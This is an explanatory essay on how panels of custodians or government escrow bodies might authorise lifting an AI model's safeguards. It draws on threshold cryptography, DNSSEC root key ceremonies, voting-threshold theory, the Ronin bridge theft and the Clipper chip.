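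FROST takes two rounds of messages, one for the disguised random numbers and one for the answers. Each signer uses two random numbers instead of one, to defeat a cheat who runs several signings at once. The specification is an informational document from a research group, not an official internet standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own threshold cryptography project, and in 2023 it published a draft call for schemes that experts could analyse in public, including ones for signing, decryption and key generation.

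For an AI model, the server would hold the custodians' public key and lift a safeguard only when it received a request with a valid signature. This is per-use authorisation, because the custodians approve one stated use and release nothing that could be reused for another. It works only for hosted models, because a signature cannot rearrange weights on a private computer. Even on a hosted model, it constrains the developer no more than any other server permission does. It would still leave evidence, because an inspector with access to the server's records could look for unlocked sessions that had no signed request.

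A FROST threshold signature looks like one person's signature, so anyone who wants to hold the custodians to account cannot tell from it which three of the five signed. In a simpler design, each custodian would sign separately and the server would count the signatures. This needs no secret sharing, and everyone can see who approved. A threshold scheme keeps the same public key when the panel's membership changes, but it would need a separate record of who signed.

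### What the custodians would sign

The signature covers an exact message, and changing one character makes it invalid. How well signing protects custodians therefore depends on how much the message specifies. No AI developer is publicly known to use such a message, but a reasonable message for a security firm might contain the following.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
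| User | Two named testers, each with a registered physical security key | A colleague or a thief uses the approval |
| Model version | One exact release | The approval carries over to a more capable successor |
| Safeguard | The filter on exploit development; the biology filter stays on | An approval for one field opens another |
| Purpose | Testing one hospital's network, with the hospital's consent | Reviewers have nothing to compare the log with |
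| Expiry | Fourteen days after approval | A short job becomes permanent access |
| Request number | A number the server accepts once | The user submits an old approval again |

A server can automatically check all of these except the purpose. Software can look for signs that a user has gone outside the hospital's network, but it cannot tell from a line of text whether the hospital has consented.

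Custodians also have to know what they are signing. If a compromised computer shows them a request for fourteen days but passes a request for fourteen months to the signing program, they will produce a valid signature on the wrong request. Each custodian therefore needs a device that displays the message independently of whoever prepared it.

### The internet's root key

The best-known public example of shared key custody protects the Domain Name System, the directory that turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so computers can detect forged entries. The signatures form a chain that begins with one key for the top of the directory, the root key-signing key. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, manages this key through an affiliate, PTI, which performs the IANA functions. PTI regularly uses the key to sign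 a second key, which the American company Verisign holds and uses to sign the directory itself.

Twenty-one outsiders take part in this. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven cryptographic officers for each of two sites, in Virginia and California, and seven more people who hold shares for recovering the key after a disaster. They come from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and China, and four have served since 2010. They volunteer by submitting a statement of interest and are not elected. The rules exclude anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign. IANA says it appoints them to improve the wider internet community's confidence in the system.

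A ceremony takes place about every three months. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, three of the seven officers' smart cards are needed to activate the signing device, and the organisers try to have at least four officers present in case one drops out. An administrator follows a script, an internal witness records every departure from it, and an outside auditor attends. ICANN broadcasts the event. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reports that recovery requires five of the seven share-holders.

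The cards switch on a device that already contains the whole key, so this scheme differs from both Shamir's cheque machine and threshold signing. Its security depends on the hardware. The device never connects to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering, as an officer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

The officers' authorisation, however, closely resembles the scoped request described above. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes a file that Verisign prepares a month or two ahead, listing the exact keys to be signed and the calendar quarter in which they will be used. At the *Root KSK Ceremony 61* in April 2026, the task was to sign the key for the third quarter of that year and to destroy two old devices. Each approval covers specified keys for a specified quarter, and the next quarter needs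 another ceremony.

A faulty safe lock delayed a 2020 root key ceremony in California by four days. Staff found the fault on 11 February, the day before the ceremony was due, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). They had been replacing the locks because the manufacturer was retiring the model. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) recounts that the first replacement went smoothly, but the old lock on the second safe failed and a locksmith had to drill into it. Slides by ICANN (2020) record the worry that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open, leaving too few of them to proceed.

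Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling at all. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reported that four of them sent their safe-deposit box keys to ICANN and PTI staff, who acted as their surrogates at the April ceremony. Only seven people were on site. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the keys went to different staff members, that the officers took part remotely, and that the ceremony would produce nine months of signatures instead of three, so nobody would have to meet again that year.

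This was a sensible response, and the officers had agreed to it by sending their keys. But it shows how far the officers' power depends on the operator's rules. Their smart cards stay in the operator's building, in boxes that open with the officer's key together with a guard key. A member of the operator's staff holds the guard key, under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024). Once staff also held the officers' keys, the operator no longer physically needed three outsiders to reach the signing device. ICANN's own policy body had allowed this by revising the governing document on 6 April, 17 days before the ceremony, according to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony*. An AI developer that housed its custodians' cards and wrote their emergency procedures would be in the same position, with a much stronger motive to take advantage of it.

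The root-zone officers also have an easier task than custodians of an AI model would. They meet four times a year to vouch that the staff followed the script, and they do not have to decide whether the next quarter's signatures should be issued. A panel for AI would have to judge a stream of applications from strangers, many of them disputable.

### A lost share

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had the opposite failure in 2025, when its custodians had too much power to block. The association elects its officers and directors with Helios, an online system that encrypts the votes. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result, and the rules required all three parts. IACR (2025) announced on 21 November that one trustee had irretrievably lost his private key through an honest mistake. The other two had already submitted their parts of the decryption,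 but the result could not be decrypted without the third, so the association declared the election void and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December.

The trustees were specialists in this subject. Their 3-of-3 rule prevented any two of them from secretly reading individual votes or counting the result early, and Heise's *WTF* observed that the association had evidently considered such collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. For the second election, the association changed to a 2-of-3 threshold and promised the trustees a written procedure. The new threshold allowed the election to survive the loss of one key, but it also allowed two trustees to collude. Moti Yung, who had lost his key, resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, whom IACR had listed as its sitting president, replaced him.

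Helios worked as designed. Each trustee computes a partial decryption without revealing a private key, so the complete key never existed in one place. This protected the system against a dishonest insider, but it also meant that nobody had a backup copy.

For AI models, the damage from a lost share would depend on the kind of key. If custodians only sign requests to a server, the developer can install a new public key and the panel can start again after some delay. But the developer could then also replace the panel's key whenever it likes, unless a law or contract forbids it. If custodians hold shares of a weight key and the developer has deleted its copy, losing too many shares would make the locked ability permanently unrecoverable, and the developer would have to train it into a model again.

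### Honest requests and careful custodians

A valid threshold signature shows that at least t shares went into it and that nobody has changed the message since, but not how the shares came to be used. If t is three, a thief with three custodians' devices and passwords could produce a signature as valid as one the custodians agreed to after a week of debate. IRTF's *FROST* (2023), an early draft of the specification, notes that security proofs for threshold schemes generally assume an attacker controls fewer than t participants.

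The mathematics of splitting a key cannot verify that a request is honest. Suppose a criminal group applies as a testing firm and sends all five custodians the same forged letter of consent from a hospital. If none of them calls the hospital, the group gets its approval. Requiring five signatures instead of three would not help, because all five custodians would be relying on the same forgery. Extra custodians improve the decision only if at least one of them checks something the others have not.

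Splitting a key also doesn't ensure that the custodians use good judgment. One panel might approve nearly everything because refusals bring complaints, and another might refuse nearly everything because only approvals can lead to scandal. The cryptography would work correctly in both cases. An approval produces a signature that anyone can check years later, but the scheme keeps no record of refusals. Unless the rules required custodians to write them down, a rejected applicant would have no proof of who refused or that anyone had read the application.

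## Choosing how many custodians must agree

A panel that shares an unlocking key must decide how many of its members have to approve a request. A low number makes it easier for a bad request to get through, while a high number means that an illness or a lost share can stop the panel from acting. A high number also makes a fully staffed panel more likely to refuse requests it should grant, which leaves the model as its developer set it. Simple probability can show roughly how likely these errors are.

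### What a threshold does to a bad request

Suppose that each of n custodians approves a certain kind of request with probability p. Suppose also that they decide independently, so that one custodian's answer is no guide to another's. The chance that at least t of them approve is

P(at least t of n) = Σ [ n! / (j! (n − j)!) ] × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = t to j = n

The part in square brackets counts the ways of picking j custodians out of n. The rest is the probability that those j approve and the others do not. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses this binomial formula to study committees that choose investment projects. The members want the same thing but have imperfect judgement, so they sometimes approve a bad project and sometimes reject a good one. Requiring more approvals from a committee of fixed size makes it less likely to approve bad projects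 but more likely to reject good ones.

The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often the custodians of an AI model make mistakes.

Let each of five custodians give improper consent to a bad request with probability 0.05, through carelessness, a bribe or a stolen device. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the request succeeds with probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116

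which is about 0.12%. The table gives the same calculation for every threshold, together with two others that become important later.

| Rule | Bad request passes (each custodian approves with probability 0.05) | Enough custodians are available (each with probability 0.9) | Justified request passes (each custodian approves with probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 22.6% | over 99.9% | 99.0% |
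| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | over 99.9% | 91.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 99.1% | 68.3% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 91.9% | 33.7% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% | 7.8% |

Unanimity looks excellent if we consider only bad requests. Even requiring three of five custodians to agree seems to make wrongful unlocking, where custodians approve a request they should have refused, about forty times less likely than with a single custodian, though this figure depends heavily on the assumption that the custodians' decisions are independent.

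### The effective threshold

Multiplying 0.05 by itself three times is correct only if the three lapses have nothing to do with one another. Add a 5% chance that one power, such as a government, can compel three of the five custodians to approve. The probability of wrongful unlocking becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00116 = 0.0511

or about 5.1%. Almost all of this comes from the one shared weakness, and making the custodians more careful would barely change it.

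The effective threshold is the smallest number of independent decisions that can unlock the model. In this example, the nominal threshold is three but the effective threshold is one, because a single decision by that power produces three approvals.

Ordinary arrangements can lower the effective threshold. Custodians who all live in one jurisdiction must obey the same courts and secret orders. An authority that appoints all the custodians can choose people who share its views and decline to reappoint anyone who disappoints it. A sole funder has similar influence over the panel and may never need to mention the funding. Dependence on a single source of technical advice is easier to overlook because it doesn't require anyone to pressure the custodians. If the developer's engineers write the only assessment of what an unlocked model can do, a mistake in that assessment misleads every custodian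 who relies on it.

These ties make the custodians more likely, though not certain, to go wrong together, and the danger grows quickly with the number of custodians affected. If the power in the example could compel only one custodian, the failure rate under 3-of-5 would be 0.18%. With two it would be 0.82%, and with three it would be 5.1%, because the power would no longer need anyone else. A sensible appointment rule would therefore keep any single government, appointing body or funder well short of t seats.

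Another remedy is to raise the threshold to 4-of-5, so that a power that commands three custodians still needs one of the other two. This lowers the failure rate against bad requests from 5.1% to 0.49%, but it also halves the share of justified requests that pass, from 68.3% to 33.7%. Replacing two of the three exposed custodians with people beyond that power's reach instead lowers the failure rate to 0.18% and need not block any justified requests.

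Custodians can also lower the effective threshold by agreeing among themselves how to vote. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, considers a committee of five in which three votes carry a proposal and members are equally likely to vote either way. Each member gets the result they want 11/16 of the time. If three of them secretly agree to vote together as their majority prefers, their success rate rises to 12/16. They therefore have a reason to make the pact, and once they do, two people can decide for all five. With the earlier figure of 0.05 for improper consent, the pact would raise the failure rate from 0.12% to 0.73%, although the signatures would look the same as before.

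*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before policy can change. It counts two legislative chambers as one veto player if they have the same political composition. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule and applies it to Italy, where the upper chamber had become a duplicate of the lower. Anyone assessing a panel of custodians would likewise have to count those with the same allegiances as one, which is harder because custodians have no party labels to show those allegiances.

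### Five signatures from one company

In March 2022 a thief stole hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the Ronin bridge, which moved funds in and out of the network behind the online game Axie Infinity. The thief took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital coin tied to the dollar. Fortune (2022) reported that every withdrawal needed approval from five of the network's nine validators, the computers that sign off transactions, so the bridge nominally had a 5-of-9 threshold.

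Sky Mavis, the company behind the game Axie Infinity, ran four of the Ronin network's nine validators. The Axie DAO, an online organisation associated with the game, ran another. According to *Back to Building*, Ronin's account of the theft, Sky Mavis asked the DAO for help with a surge of users in November 2021, and the DAO allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. An attacker who took over Sky Mavis's systems could therefore produce five valid signatures, and one did so in March 2022.

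The nominal threshold was misleading even before the DAO gave its permission. One company controlled four validators and needed only one other operator to agree, so the effective threshold was two operators, and the permission reduced it to one. Something similar could happen on a panel for an AI model. A custodian going on leave during a busy month could let a colleague or the developer's staff sign in the meantime, then forget to cancel the arrangement.

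Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first public notice of the theft, explains that Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five of nine because some validators had been lagging behind the network or had got stuck. The company had in effect accepted a greater risk of wrongful approval to avoid deadlock. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. An attacker with the five compromised validators would then have needed three of the other four, but two stalled validators could now stop every transfer. If each validator independently worked 90% of the time, a 5-of-9 rule could operate 99.9% of the time and an 8-of-9 rule only 77.5%.

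Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause and began adding more, with an eventual goal of over 100. That diagnosis seems only partly right, because extra validators help if other people run them, but a company that ran eleven of twenty-one under a majority rule could still approve a transfer by itself.

The threshold also did not help anyone notice the theft. Sky Mavis discovered it six days later, after a user complained that a withdrawal of 5,000 ether had failed. The bridge had received the five signatures it required, and the company had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

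### When too few custodians can act

A panel can deadlock even when every custodian would approve, because some may be unavailable. If each custodian is independently available 90% of the time, a 3-of-5 panel can act 99.1% of the time, but a 5-of-5 panel only 59.0%. A temporary absence causes a delay, but a lost key share can block the panel permanently. The cryptologists' association could not decrypt an election because its 3-of-3 rule required every share and one was lost.

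An approval can come too late to be useful, as when a security team wants an unlocked model to analyse an attack in progress. Rae quotes Rousseau's rule that the more urgent a matter is, the smaller the required margin of votes should be, and that a majority of one is enough when the decision cannot wait. A panel could set a lower threshold for urgent requests, provided that the permission expired quickly and applicants could not label every request urgent.

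Absences, like improper approvals, can be linked. The pandemic kept the officers of the internet's root key at home at the same time, which no one could have foreseen from an average availability of 90%. Spreading custodians over several countries protects the panel against one government's orders and one country's emergencies, but the custodians then need a way to review and sign requests remotely.

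A larger panel reduces several errors together. With seven custodians and a threshold of four, the same illustrative figures give

- a bad request passing 0.02% of the time, against 0.12% under 3-of-5
- enough custodians available 99.7% of the time, against 99.1%
- a justified request passing 71.0% of the time, against 68.3%.

Sah and Stiglitz explain that organisations limit their membership because each additional member needs time and money to evaluate projects. They also show that the best threshold rises as the committee grows, but by less than one for each new member. A panel that grew from five to seven and still required unanimity would raise its threshold by two, which is more than this result supports. For AI custodians, a shortage of suitable people may limit the committee's size more than cost does, since few experts in hacking or virology are independent of developers, governments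 and each other.

### Why high thresholds protect the default

Even if every custodian is always available, a panel can refuse too many justified requests. Suppose each custodian favours a justified request with probability 0.6. The probability is below 1 because the evidence is seldom complete, and because people tend to blame a custodian more for a bad approval than for a bad refusal. The request passes 68.3% of the time if three of the five custodians must agree, but only 7.8% of the time if all five must. If each custodian is also available only 90% of the time and the panel treats an absence as a refusal, the pass rate under the three-of-five rule drops to 57.5%.

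Rae distinguishes two ways a committee can disappoint a member. It can reject a proposal the member supports, which he calls unwanted stability, or adopt one the member opposes, which is unwanted change. In his committee of five, where every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, a threshold of three produces each outcome 5/32 of the time. Requiring unanimity eliminates unwanted change, since any member can block a proposal, but it raises unwanted stability to 15/32, so the total rises from 10/32 to 15/32. If both disappointments matter equally, majority rule gives the lowest total, and every stricter rule lets a minority that opposes change block a majority that wants it.

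Whether they matter equally depends on one's view of the existing arrangement. Rae mentions a historical council that required a two-thirds vote in each of its three chambers and then agreement among the chambers. He calls this a fine hedge against doctrinal error, "if we assume the existing doctrine is altogether correct."

Tsebelis reaches a similar result by looking at which alternatives could win. Each veto player prefers some set of policies to the current one, and only a policy in every player's set can replace it. Adding a veto player can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it. The overlap also tends to shrink as the players' views move further apart, and when it is small, only modest changes can pass. A panel that requires unanimity and has very different members might agree to lift one filter for fourteen days even if it would reject a year's access.

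Under a 5-of-5 rule, every custodian has a veto, so one refusal blocks a request even if the other four custodians have changed their minds and now support it. This matters because a safeguard can outlast the need for it. The case for a filter is weaker once a freely available model has the ability that the filter restricts, but a single unpersuaded custodian can still keep the filter on for an applicant. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it takes three refusals to block a request.

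Tsebelis remarks that "default solution" is a better general term than "status quo", and it is also more accurate for AI models. In a legislature, the policy that a high threshold protects is often a law that an earlier legislature passed. The custodians of an AI model instead inherit a default that a company chose before they saw any applications. They never voted on it and might not have approved it.

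The developer can also change the default without the custodians, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2, which blocks less than its predecessor. It could equally make its filters stricter. Suppose a stricter filter blocks a hundred kinds of legitimate work that were open to everyone, so that each now requires an application. On the figures above, a 3-of-5 panel would approve about 68 of the hundred applications, and a 5-of-5 panel about 8. The developer would have blocked all hundred with one internal decision, while reopening each for a single applicant would take three or five outside approvals.

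In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2003) trace the unfairness of a supermajority rule, which demands more than a simple majority, to its unequal treatment of the options. A change needs a large share of the votes, while the default can win with far fewer. They argue that privileging the default is arbitrary unless someone can justify the choice of default. They also consider a rule that holds both options to the same standard. Under such a rule, a panel of five custodians might need four votes to lift a filter and four to keep it. If three voted to lift it and two to keep it, neither option would win.

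When neither side has enough votes, the model still has to behave in some way when the next user sends a request. Goodin and List accept that their symmetrical rule doesn't settle such cases and that another procedure, such as a court, must. They prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat the options alike and always produce a winner when one side has more votes. Simple majority gives minorities no veto, while the usual supermajority doesn't treat the options alike. Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* had raised the same problem with the ideal of government by consensus. If a group needed unanimity to keep a policy as well as to change it, it might agree to neither.

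The custodians could reduce the arbitrariness without adopting a symmetrical rule by voting on the default itself whenever the developer released a new model or changed a filter. The threshold would then protect a default they had accepted. This would give them much more power than deciding individual applications does, and developers would probably resist it.

In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg makes the broadest case against high thresholds. She argues that supermajority rules give some people's judgements more weight than others' and create a minority veto that powerful groups can use as easily as vulnerable ones. One of her examples is a 2005 referendum on electoral reform in British Columbia, Canada. The reform won a majority in 77 of 79 districts and 57.7% of the total vote, but failed because the government had required 60%.

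Her argument rests on the equal respect that a democracy owes its citizens, but custodians are not citizens voting on their common life. Experts on a panel of five suffer no great indignity when four outvote one or one blocks four. The argument about who benefits from the veto applies more directly. On a panel for AI models, a high threshold helps whoever is content with the default, usually the developer that set it. It may also suit established security firms that already have access and would rather not have new competitors.

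Some of this effect would never appear in a panel's records. Schwartzberg told CMC Forum that when a supermajority rule is likely to defeat a bill, the bill never comes to the floor. Similarly, if small testing firms knew that a panel approved one justified request in thirteen, most would not spend weeks on an application. A very restrictive panel could then look lenient because it had refused few requests.

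### When a bias towards restriction is right

The usual argument for a high threshold is that a wrongful unlocking is worse than a wrongful refusal. A refused applicant can apply again, but nobody can take back a pathogen's design once a malicious user has it. On this view, the bias towards refusal is a precaution, and custodians should accept many wrongful refusals to prevent one wrongful unlocking.

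Critics of supermajorities accept that a bias toward one outcome is sometimes justified. Schwartzberg allows it on moral or factual grounds in limited circumstances, such as jury decisions. Goodin and List cite the presumption of innocence, which makes conviction deliberately hard. They contrast it with civil trials, where a court decides on the balance of probabilities because neither side deserves an advantage. The disagreement is about which requests to an AI model justify a bias as criminal charges do.

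Sah and Stiglitz's model can show how unequal the errors have to be. Let a be the share of applications that are justified, H the harm from one wrongful unlocking and B the benefit from one justified unlocking. Raising the threshold by one is worthwhile if

H / B > [ a / (1 − a) ] × [ fall in the chance that a justified request passes ] / [ fall in the chance that a bad request passes ]

Suppose that nine applications in ten are justified, and keep the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05 from the table. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 lowers the chance of approving a justified application by 34.6 percentage points and the chance of approving an unjustified one by 0.113 points. The stricter rule is then better only if a wrongful unlocking does more than about 2,800 times as much harm as a justified one does good. 5-of-5 is better than 4-of-5 only if that ratio exceeds about 79,000, and 3-of-5 is better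 than 2-of-5 once it exceeds about 97.

If an unlocked biology model could help someone start a pandemic, the harm might be far more than 79,000 times the benefit of one ordinary research project. Permission to test one hospital's network for two weeks carries less risk, because the worst result may be a single break-in that investigators can trace and the hospital can repair. For such requests, a 3-of-5 or even 2-of-5 threshold looks more reasonable.

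A panel that cannot find independent members has good reason to require more signatures, although finding independent members would still be better. With the 5% chance that one power can compel three custodians, 4-of-5 becomes better than 3-of-5 at a ratio of only about 67.

The defence also depends on whether the custodians can reverse an approval, so it is much stronger for releasing a weight key, which nobody can recall, than for authorising one use on a server. It still applies to a hosted model if a single answer can do lasting harm, because revoking access does not erase what the user has already read.

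A high threshold also makes sense only if wrongly refusing to lift a safeguard is safer than wrongly lifting it, which isn't always the case. Tsebelis observes that the ability to decide quickly is valuable when an outside shock upsets a good arrangement, or when inaction is itself harmful. During an outbreak, or after criminals have found a flaw in hospital software, patients may die while the custodians wait for certainty, and those losses are as irreversible as the ones the threshold guards against.

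A refusal is also useful only if the applicant can't get the ability elsewhere. Once a comparable open model is available, a strict panel mostly inconveniences honest applicants who respect its decision, so strictness is easier to justify for the newest abilities than for older ones.

Finally, a high threshold protects the default, so it favors restriction only while the default is restrictive. If a developer loosened its filters for commercial reasons, users would no longer need to apply, and the custodians would have nothing to refuse. If the panel could also tighten a filter but needed all five votes to do so, the high threshold would protect the looser setting. The argument from irreversible harm would then count against the threshold.

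No single threshold suits all these cases. Schwartzberg calls a supermajority threshold a "blunt instrument", and prefers procedures that slow a decision down without giving a minority the power to stop it. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, objects that her procedures also favour the status quo. She would, for example, let a legislature amend a constitution by majority votes separated in time, followed by ratification, which still favours the existing text. He is right, but it matters to custodians whether the bias comes from a delay or from a minority veto. Two 3-of-5 votes a week apart would give the panel time to discover a stolen device or a forged letter, and no single member could block the request.

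Stopping an approved use can also require fewer custodians than starting it, and need not take a majority. Rae notes that the US Supreme Court agrees to hear a case when four of its nine justices want to. If any one of five custodians could suspend access, and each had a 5% chance of doing so needlessly during a job, more than a fifth of legitimate jobs would be interrupted. Requiring two custodians would reduce that to 2.3%. If each custodian had a 60% chance of recognising a real misuse, requiring two would still stop it 91.3% of the time, so long as the custodians could see the log and the server's operator obeyed them.

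## Escrow with a government body or safety institute

Few people are both expert and independent enough to serve on a panel of custodians, so a government could instead place the unlocking key with a public body that already has technical staff and secure buildings. This arrangement is called escrow, a term from property sales, in which a neutral party holds the deed until the buyer has paid.

### Storing, deciding and checking

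An escrow body can do up to three jobs. It can store the key, which requires strong safes and reliable staff. It can decide when to use the key, which requires the expertise to judge whether an applicant's project justifies the danger. It can also check afterwards whether the use matched the approval, which requires the logs but not the key.

How much a storing body decides depends on the wording of the conditions for releasing the key. A clerk can apply the rule "release the key on receipt of a valid court order", but would be making policy if the rule were "release the key if the benefits outweigh the risks".

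The developer normally keeps the weights and runs the servers, so an institute that held only the key could prevent safeguards from being lifted but could not lift them against the developer's wishes. The institute's approval would not help an applicant the developer had turned down unless a law required the developer to serve anyone the institute approved.

### The Clipper chip

The main precedent for public escrow is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. The chip was designed to scramble phone calls so that only investigators with a lawful wiretap could listen in. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, described the system in September 1994. Both knew it well but were hardly neutral, since Smid managed the escrow programme and Denning had reviewed it as an outside expert.

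Each chip had its own key, an 80-bit number that could unlock every call the chip encrypted. Before a chip went into a telephone device, a computer in a guarded room generated the key and split it into two components. Neither component alone revealed anything about the key, so recovering it required both (a 2-of-2 threshold). The Department of Justice (1994) named NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division as the escrow agents that would hold the components.

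Officers from both escrow agencies had to be in the room while technicians programmed the chips. If one officer needed to step out, everyone left and the officers double-locked the door. The officers carried the key components away on floppy disks, in numbered packages that would show any tampering. Each agency kept its disks in safes that took two people to open.

The Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) set the rules for releasing a key from escrow. The steps in a federal criminal case were as follows, with practical details from Denning and Smid.

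1. Investigators obtain legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, and take the order to the telephone company to get access to the line.
2. If the calls are scrambled, they run them through a special computer, the decrypt processor, which reads the chip's identity number.
3. They send both escrow agents a certification. It names the agency and the person responsible, the source of the legal authority, the date it ends, the chip and the decrypt processor.
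4. Each agent releases its component. Officers carry the disks to the listening site and load them into the processor, which combines the components and decrypts the calls.
5. When the surveillance ends, or sooner, the investigators erase the key and confirm this to the agents.

The certification was narrow, much like the scoped request that a panel of AI custodians might sign, but the key decrypted every call made with that chip. It decrypted both sides of each conversation, because both ends of a call used the same temporary key. The time limit depended on the investigators erasing the key, since automatic deletion was only planned. The escrow agents could instead have kept the key and decrypted only the calls that the court order covered, which would have been closer to per-use authorisation.

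When Denning and Smid wrote, the agents had released no working keys, so nobody had tested the procedure on a real case. The government was still planning an automated version that would let investigators decrypt calls within two hours of a valid certification.

### What the split secured

NIST and the Treasury division were separate agencies, but almost everyone else with a role in the system also belonged to the executive branch.

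| Role | Who had it | Branch of government |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising the wiretap | A judge | Courts |
| Certifying the wiretap to the agents | The investigating agency, such as the FBI | Executive (Justice) |
| Holding one component | NIST | Executive (Commerce) |
| Holding the other component | Automated Systems Division | Executive (Treasury) |
| Choosing the agents and issuing the release rules | The Attorney General | Executive (Justice) |
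| Checking compliance | Department of Justice | Executive (Justice) |

The split protected the keys well against theft. A burglar who emptied NIST's safes would have had only half of every key and could not have decrypted a call. Each safe took two people to open, so an inside theft would have needed at least four conspirators, two at each agency.

Splitting the key between two agents gave much less protection against a false request. The agents received a certification that cited the court order by its docket number, but the rules did not require anyone to show them the order itself. Both agents relied on the same certification, so a single false one could have released both components. A government lawyer also had to confirm that the wiretap was lawful, but if the investigating agency had supplied the certification, the lawyer could do this after the agents had received it. The Department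 of Justice wrote that each agent "shall release" its component on receiving the certification, so the agents had almost no discretion. The telephone company was better placed to notice a missing court order because it was to be shown the order.

The split gave very little protection against the executive branch as a whole. The Attorney General had chosen both agents and issued their rules, and the President had authority over all three departments. The scheme nominally required two agents to cooperate, but a determined administration could have directed both, so the effective threshold was one. Judges and the criminal law on wiretapping did restrain the executive, but they would have done so equally if one agency had held the whole key.

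Oversight after keys were released was not independent either. The Department of Justice sponsored the system and was responsible for auditing it, and its own FBI was due to be the first agency to use it. The department could investigate key releases for state wiretaps but did not have to. If investigators broke the release rules, a defendant could not have evidence thrown out on that ground. Outsiders had some visibility, since the department promised to log every transaction and note each key release in its wiretap reports to Congress.

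In *Key Escrow Encryption Program*, the department's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Harris (1994) nevertheless called the agents "two independent entities". She listed four qualifications the government had looked for: experience with sensitive material, technical knowledge, the ability to respond around the clock, and a public reputation for reliability and effectiveness. She did not list independence from the executive, but she stressed that the Treasury division was outside the Treasury's law-enforcement agencies. She also argued that executive agencies made sense, especially for getting the system running. That is a fair reason to use them for a trial period, but the people whose calls the keys could decrypt had no promise that the arrangement would end.

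### Why buyers stayed away

The government never made Clipper compulsory, so it had to persuade people to buy it. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) summarises the public comments on the proposal. They came from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, and nearly everyone outside government was opposed. Most of these responses reached NIST through the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, so they are a poor sample of public opinion, but some of the objections deserved better answers than NIST gave.

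Fifteen industry organisations objected that the encryption method was secret. NIST replied that it had to be, since otherwise manufacturers could build the same strong encryption without the escrow. Outside cryptographers, including Denning, had examined the method and reported no significant risk of a hidden weakness, but buyers could not check this themselves.

Nineteen industry organisations and seven federal bodies complained that they had not been told how the escrow would work. The government had asked for comments in July 1993 but did not name the escrow agents until February 1994. NIST answered that the technical benefits of the standard did not depend on who held the keys. That may have been procedurally correct, but customers deciding whether to trust an escrow system want to know above all who the agents are and when they will release the keys.

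Some commenters doubted that criminals would use the Clipper chip. Harris expected that many would, because it would be convenient and compatible with everyone else's equipment. Few people bought it. Strong encryption software without escrow, such as PGP, was freely available, and Crypto Museum, a site on the history of cipher machines, attributes Clipper's early failure to such programs. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the escrow. By 1996 the chip was defunct, and its only significant customer had been the Department of Justice.

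Clipper's failure is stronger evidence against voluntary escrow than against compulsory escrow. Callers could avoid Clipper by buying other encryption. Users of an AI model cannot buy the same model without its lock, but they can switch to an open-weight model or to a developer outside the scheme. A developer that joined a voluntary scheme would therefore have to accept an outside body's refusals while its competitors went on serving whomever they liked.

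### Which objections carry over

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), by eleven cryptographers and security engineers, set out the classic case against systems that would give governments fast and secret access to encrypted data, whoever held the keys. After the director of the FBI and the British prime minister revived the idea, the same eleven and four new co-authors wrote *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). It concluded that such access would do even more damage than it would have in the 1990s, because far more of society had come to depend on encryption.

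Their basic objection is that escrow creates a way into private data where none existed. Two callers can set up a key for one conversation and destroy it when they hang up, after which nobody can decrypt the call. Escrow removes this protection because somebody has to keep the means of recovering the key. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a key that lifts an AI model's safeguards, because that key protects no one's private messages and the developer can already run the model without safeguards. But privacy becomes a concern again if the escrow body also checks the logs. The record of a hospital's penetration test lists the hospital's weaknesses, and a public institute that collected hundreds of such records would have to guard them as closely as the key.

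The objection about concentrated targets applies fully here. Attackers have reason to spend much more on breaking into a body that holds many valuable secrets than on attacking any single user. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues pointed to the theft of data from the US Office of Personnel Management, on which many federal agencies relied, and to Chinese agents who had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets. The risk is greater for a weight key than for a Clipper key, because a weight key opens every copy of a model, whereas each Clipper chip had its own key.

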